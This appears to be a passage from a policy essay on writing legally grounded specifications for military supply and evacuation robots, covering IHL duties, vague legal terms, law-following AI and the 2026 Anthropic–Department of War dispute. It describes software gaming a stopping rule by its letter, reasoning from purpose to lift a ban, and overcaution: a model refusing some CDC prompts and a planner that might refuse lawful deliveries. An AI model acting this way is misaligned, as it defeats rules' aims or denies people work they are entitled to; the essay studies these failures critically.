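The ICRC holds that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. The legal scholar Lewis, who covers AI for detention and humanitarian services as well as weapons, likewise concludes that current international law presupposes human legal agents. "The robot shall comply with Article 12" is therefore a badly formed requirement, because a robot has no legal duties to breach.

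Design can still determine whether people are able to comply with the law. Suppose one duty officer must approve every stop near an inhabited building, and thirty robots each send a request every ten minutes. The officer would receive 180 requests an hour and have twenty seconds for each, which is too little time to carry out the legal duty. The ICRC warns of a similar problem in targeting, where a person who relies only on the software's output becomes a "human rubber stamp".

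The writer should therefore work out what each person needs from the machine to do their duty. To comply with Article 12, for example, medics need triage software that shows each casualty's wounds, the time since injury and the reason for the ranking, and lets them change the order with a single action. A numbered list alone wouldn't be enough, even if the ranking were accurate.

The specification also has to identify the responsible person. Blycha and colleagues observe that existing technical standards for AI agents can establish that a system had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every system to at least one identified legal person. For a robot, this could be as simple as not starting a mission until an officer's name is on record.

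The objection is partly right. According to workshop proceedings published by the Institute for Law & AI, international humanitarian law mainly regulates how weapons are used, not how they are designed. Even for nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice looked primarily at the circumstances of use. A design requirement for an unarmed robot must therefore usually be inferred from a duty that someone else will have later, and a manufacturer can dispute that inference.

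### Terms without thresholds

Programmers who wrote code to enforce the same speed limit produced programs that issued anywhere from no tickets to hundreds, even though a speed limit is far more exact than terms like "excessive" or "feasible" in the law of armed conflict. The Institute for Law & AI quotes a German statement that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible.

Soldiers work with the same words, though, without a list of which detours are feasible. Training, rules of engagement and standing procedures make the words more specific, and soldiers use their judgement in the cases these don't settle. An army can make the words more specific for a robot in much the same way.

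That comparison slightly understates the risk from machines. Lieutenants make slightly different mistakes from one another, and some of them notice when a procedure doesn't fit. A fleet of robots that shares one settings file can repeat the same mistake on every trip, which at Ukraine's October rate means about a thousand times a day. Procedures for robots therefore need more senior approval than procedures for soldiers, and probably an expiry date.

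A language model could fill the gap with its own judgement of what is reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI describes research that found remarkable similarities between models' judgements and people's. When deciding whether someone was negligent, both jurors and models give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. An army shouldn't judge precautions this way, because any precaution that no brigade yet takes would seem unreasonable to require.

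Even if a model had no such bias and could predict what experienced commanders would call feasible better than any one of them could, its output would still be a prediction of a decision, and the law leaves the decision itself to someone who is accountable for it. In the hardest cases the commanders would disagree, so there would be no single answer to predict. A commander can adopt the model's estimates in advance, within limits, and record them as the commander's own decisions. The estimates then get their authority from the commander's order, however accurate the model is.

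### What the law permits

An army could obey the law and still behave in ways it would be ashamed of. For example, an empty supply robot heading for the rear may lawfully drive past a healthy family dragging suitcases towards a shelter six kilometres away. The duty to collect the wounded doesn't cover them, and the duty of constant care requires sparing them harm from military operations but doesn't extend to offering them transport.

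*Programmed to Obey* (2025) bases an argument against autonomous weapons on the fact that IHL permits force against legitimate targets but doesn't require it. A soldier can therefore hold fire even when an attack would be lawful. The article treats this human capacity to do more than the law requires as central to the regulation of war, so its objection would apply even to weapons that followed the rules better than people do.

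The argument is weaker for an unarmed robot, but it still has some force. Ukrainian crews have sent robots to fetch stranded civilians, and software that rejected every destination outside the mission order would have prevented that. A specification should let an operator divert an empty robot to help someone, with the duty officer's approval.

The law sets only a minimum, but that is not much of a defect, because an army can also add stricter rules of its own. "Do whatever is lawful" is still an incomplete instruction, because the law provides limits and a few duties to act, and the army has to supply most of the aims. If five routes lead to a platoon and the law rules out one, the planner still needs a reason to choose among the other four.

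### What the law doesn't mention

No treaty specifies which of two robots should reverse when they meet on a single-lane track, or how long an army may keep its video of the houses the robots passed. The ICRC accepts that IHL doesn't explicitly prohibit or regulate military AI, although IHL does restrict how it is developed and used. Unusually detailed rules apply to medical robots, but even they need a lot of added policy. Of the twelve requirements suggested earlier for an evacuation robot, only four are based on the treaties alone. Five combine a treaty rule with army policy, and three are entirely policy.

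Many of the gaps in the law are harmless. When two robots block each other's way, an army could choose arbitrarily which one reverses, as long as all its robots follow the same rule. Where people could get hurt, a general duty often applies even if it doesn't mention the specific situation. For example, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians still applies when a robot loses its communications link. For specific risks, the ICRC suggests operational guidance and policy measures, as well as new legal instruments where necessary.

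Trade-offs are harder, because the law doesn't specify how much weight to give, for example, to losing robots compared with exposing civilians to danger. Whenever a choice affects people outside the army and no legal source settles it, a named official should make it.

### Rules written for human bodies

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, a party that has to abandon wounded soldiers to the enemy must leave some of its medical personnel and material with them, as far as military considerations permit. An army might leave a robot loaded with dressings beside the wounded. The dressings would count as material, but the robot can't put them on anybody, so it is no substitute for a medic. The rule on weapons for medical personnel "on board" an aircraft is also a poor fit for a drone, which has no crew on board.

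The law may sometimes require more of an army with robots than of one without them. For example, the duty to collect the wounded may extend further when robots can do it without putting rescuers at risk. The law wouldn't need to be amended for this, because it already uses words such as "feasible" and "possible". The open-ended standards that engineers dislike may therefore adapt to robots better than the exact rules, which are more likely to assume that someone is on board.

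A separate problem is how much more to require of a machine. The Institute for Law & AI reports doubts that the reasonable person standard is high enough for AI. Under one proposal, an AI system's behaviour would be unreasonable if it injured people at a higher rate than the overall rate for all humans and machines doing the same thing.

Suppose crewed lorries injure four civilians in 10,000 trips, while robots injure six in 30,000. The combined rate is 10 injuries in 40,000 trips, or 2.5 per 10,000. The robots pass because their rate is only 2. Now suppose the army retires its lorries, and the robots are two models that make 15,000 trips each, one with a rate of 1 and the other with a rate of 3. The combined rate falls to 2, so the worse model fails, although it is safer than the lorries were. An army might well want a standard that automatically becomes stricter as its fleet gets safer.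 It would have to adopt that standard as policy, because the test under IHL is whether feasible precautions were taken, not how a robot compares with the average.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws made for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. A lorry driver who glances into a courtyard soon forgets it, but robots making over 30,000 trips a month with their cameras running could give an army a record of who lives behind each gate and who visits. The duty of constant care covers harmful effects on civilians, but it isn't clear that being recorded in a database counts as one. A limit on keeping the footage would probably have to come from privacy law or the army's own policy.

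### Keeping the words and defeating the purpose

The suggested rule would let a loaded robot stop near inhabited buildings for at most ten minutes at a time. Software with the goal of keeping the robot close to the front could stop it for nine minutes, roll it forward for one, and stop it again. The robot would stand near the houses for 54 minutes of every hour without breaking the rule. If the army changed the limit to ten minutes in any hour, six robots could take turns so that one was always there.

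Strict obedience can also defeat a rule's purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. A robot that keeps to the peacetime speed limit while carrying a bleeding soldier along an empty road is obeying a rule that wasn't written for that situation.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following system should be textualist and follow the words of a law, or purposivist and follow its aim. States have partly answered this question for treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, requires them to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the ten-minute limit were in a treaty, a state could hardly defend the nine-minute trick as a good-faith interpretation.

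But reasoning from a rule's purpose can loosen it as easily as tighten it. Software that reasons from the aim of saving wounded soldiers might conclude that an ambulance should take ammunition forward, because a platoon that holds its trench will have fewer wounded. The ban on carrying ammunition in ambulances protects the enemy's trust in all of them, and a calculation about one trip would leave out the damage to that trust. A machine may therefore use a rule's purpose as a reason to consult a person, but it shouldn't lift a prohibition on its own authority.

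*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* treats how to make AI systems obey both the letter and the spirit of the law as an open question. An army can catch some failures by measuring what a rule is meant to reduce. For the stopping rule, that is the total time the fleet's loaded robots spend near each house. Someone also needs the power to stop a pattern of behaviour even if no single trip broke a rule.

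### Ethical principles, experts and law-following AI

Unlike the Geneva Conventions, defence ministries' ethical principles are written for AI. The American principles of 2020, for example, cover testing a system and switching it off, which the Conventions don't mention. But the ministries' principles are no more exact than the treaties, and they have less authority because a ministry can rewrite its own principles without anyone else's agreement. The January strategy doesn't mention the 2020 principles, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, and it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The principles also give people on the other side nothing to rely on, whereas a wounded enemy soldier can invoke Article 12.

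Aligning software with chosen experts can settle questions that the law leaves open, such as how to divide time between searching and treating. Participants in DARPA's research delegated more readily to software that decided as they would. But a trauma medic has no authority to decide what an army owes to the enemy's wounded. The choice of experts also determines much of what the software decides, since software aligned with ten medics from one brigade would probably differ from software aligned with ten from a relief agency.

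The third alternative is law-following AI, which O'Keefe and colleagues define as AI agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) adds that they should refuse even when the illegal act would serve the people in charge. O'Keefe and colleagues think such systems may matter most in government. Immunity and the prospect of a pardon already weaken the threat of punishment for officials, and prison does not deter an AI agent. A built-in refusal could prevent some unlawful acts.

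Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a robot should refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful, that breaches IHL or national rules of engagement in some other way, or that merely appears immoral. Allowing refusal goes further than using the law as a source of requirements, because the robot itself would check its orders.

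A supply robot should refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to drive into a crowd or to show the red cross over a load of shells, whoever gives them. If it is ordered to take the route through the village, it should display the expected danger, record who confirmed the order, and go. The commander may have weighed the platoon's needs correctly, and a robot that refused would be settling a question that the law leaves to the commander. Refusing can also hurt people. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an overcautious weapon can fail to protect allies, and a supply robot that refuses can leave a platoon without water.

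Some of the workshop's participants also worried that giving AI systems legal duties would draw attention away from the developers. Even if a robot followed the law perfectly, someone would have to decide which government's reading of Article 57 it should apply and which of the four lawful routes it should take. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call their account in *Law-Following AI* only a first step.

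### Lawful use as the only limit

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, disagreed over whether a military user of AI should accept any limit beyond the law. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The January strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

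The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reproduces the Department of War's main statements. Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael objected in a memorandum to terms that would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law".

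In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each restriction (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that to the extent mass surveillance is legal, it is "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

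Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Michael disputed this, telling the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception.

The court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion from the Department's supply chain don't settle whether lawfulness is a sufficient standard. The Department excluded the company in March, and Anthropic sued. In August a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate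 exclusion, made under a broader law. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the California court said that who decides which functions are safe is a question of public policy, and declined to answer it.

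Neither side argued for a model that breaks the law. Amodei's point about reliability best shows why lawfulness can't be the only standard, since a machine can do a lawful task badly. A contract allowing "any lawful use" of supply robots would permit them to drive at night even if their cameras couldn't detect someone crouching in the road.

The point about surveillance is another example of the problem of scale, and it may well be right, but it is a weaker basis for a supplier's terms because it rests on a view of what the law ought to be. A brigade with robots from five companies could end up with five such views, none of them approved by a commander or a legislature. The Department therefore has a good argument for making the decision itself, but that protects people only if someone there adds the stricter rules that the law leaves out, and its Barrier Removal Board can waive such rules.

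Most of the limits robot manufacturers set are less contentious. A manual may rule out carrying a stretcher on slopes steeper than 20 degrees, for example, and nobody calls that a veto. "Not for use near houses at night" is harder to classify, because it could describe what the camera can detect or express an opinion about how to treat civilians. A specification should separate the two. The manufacturer should state the camera's limits and supply the test results, and the commander should decide what they mean for using the robot near houses.

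Some of a supplier's limits may not appear in the contract. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the Department, but the appeals court pointed out that training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. An army that builds a stock planner on a general-purpose model might likewise find that it refuses to schedule a delivery of mortar shells. Testers should therefore give the planner lawful, ordinary orders as well as unlawful ones.
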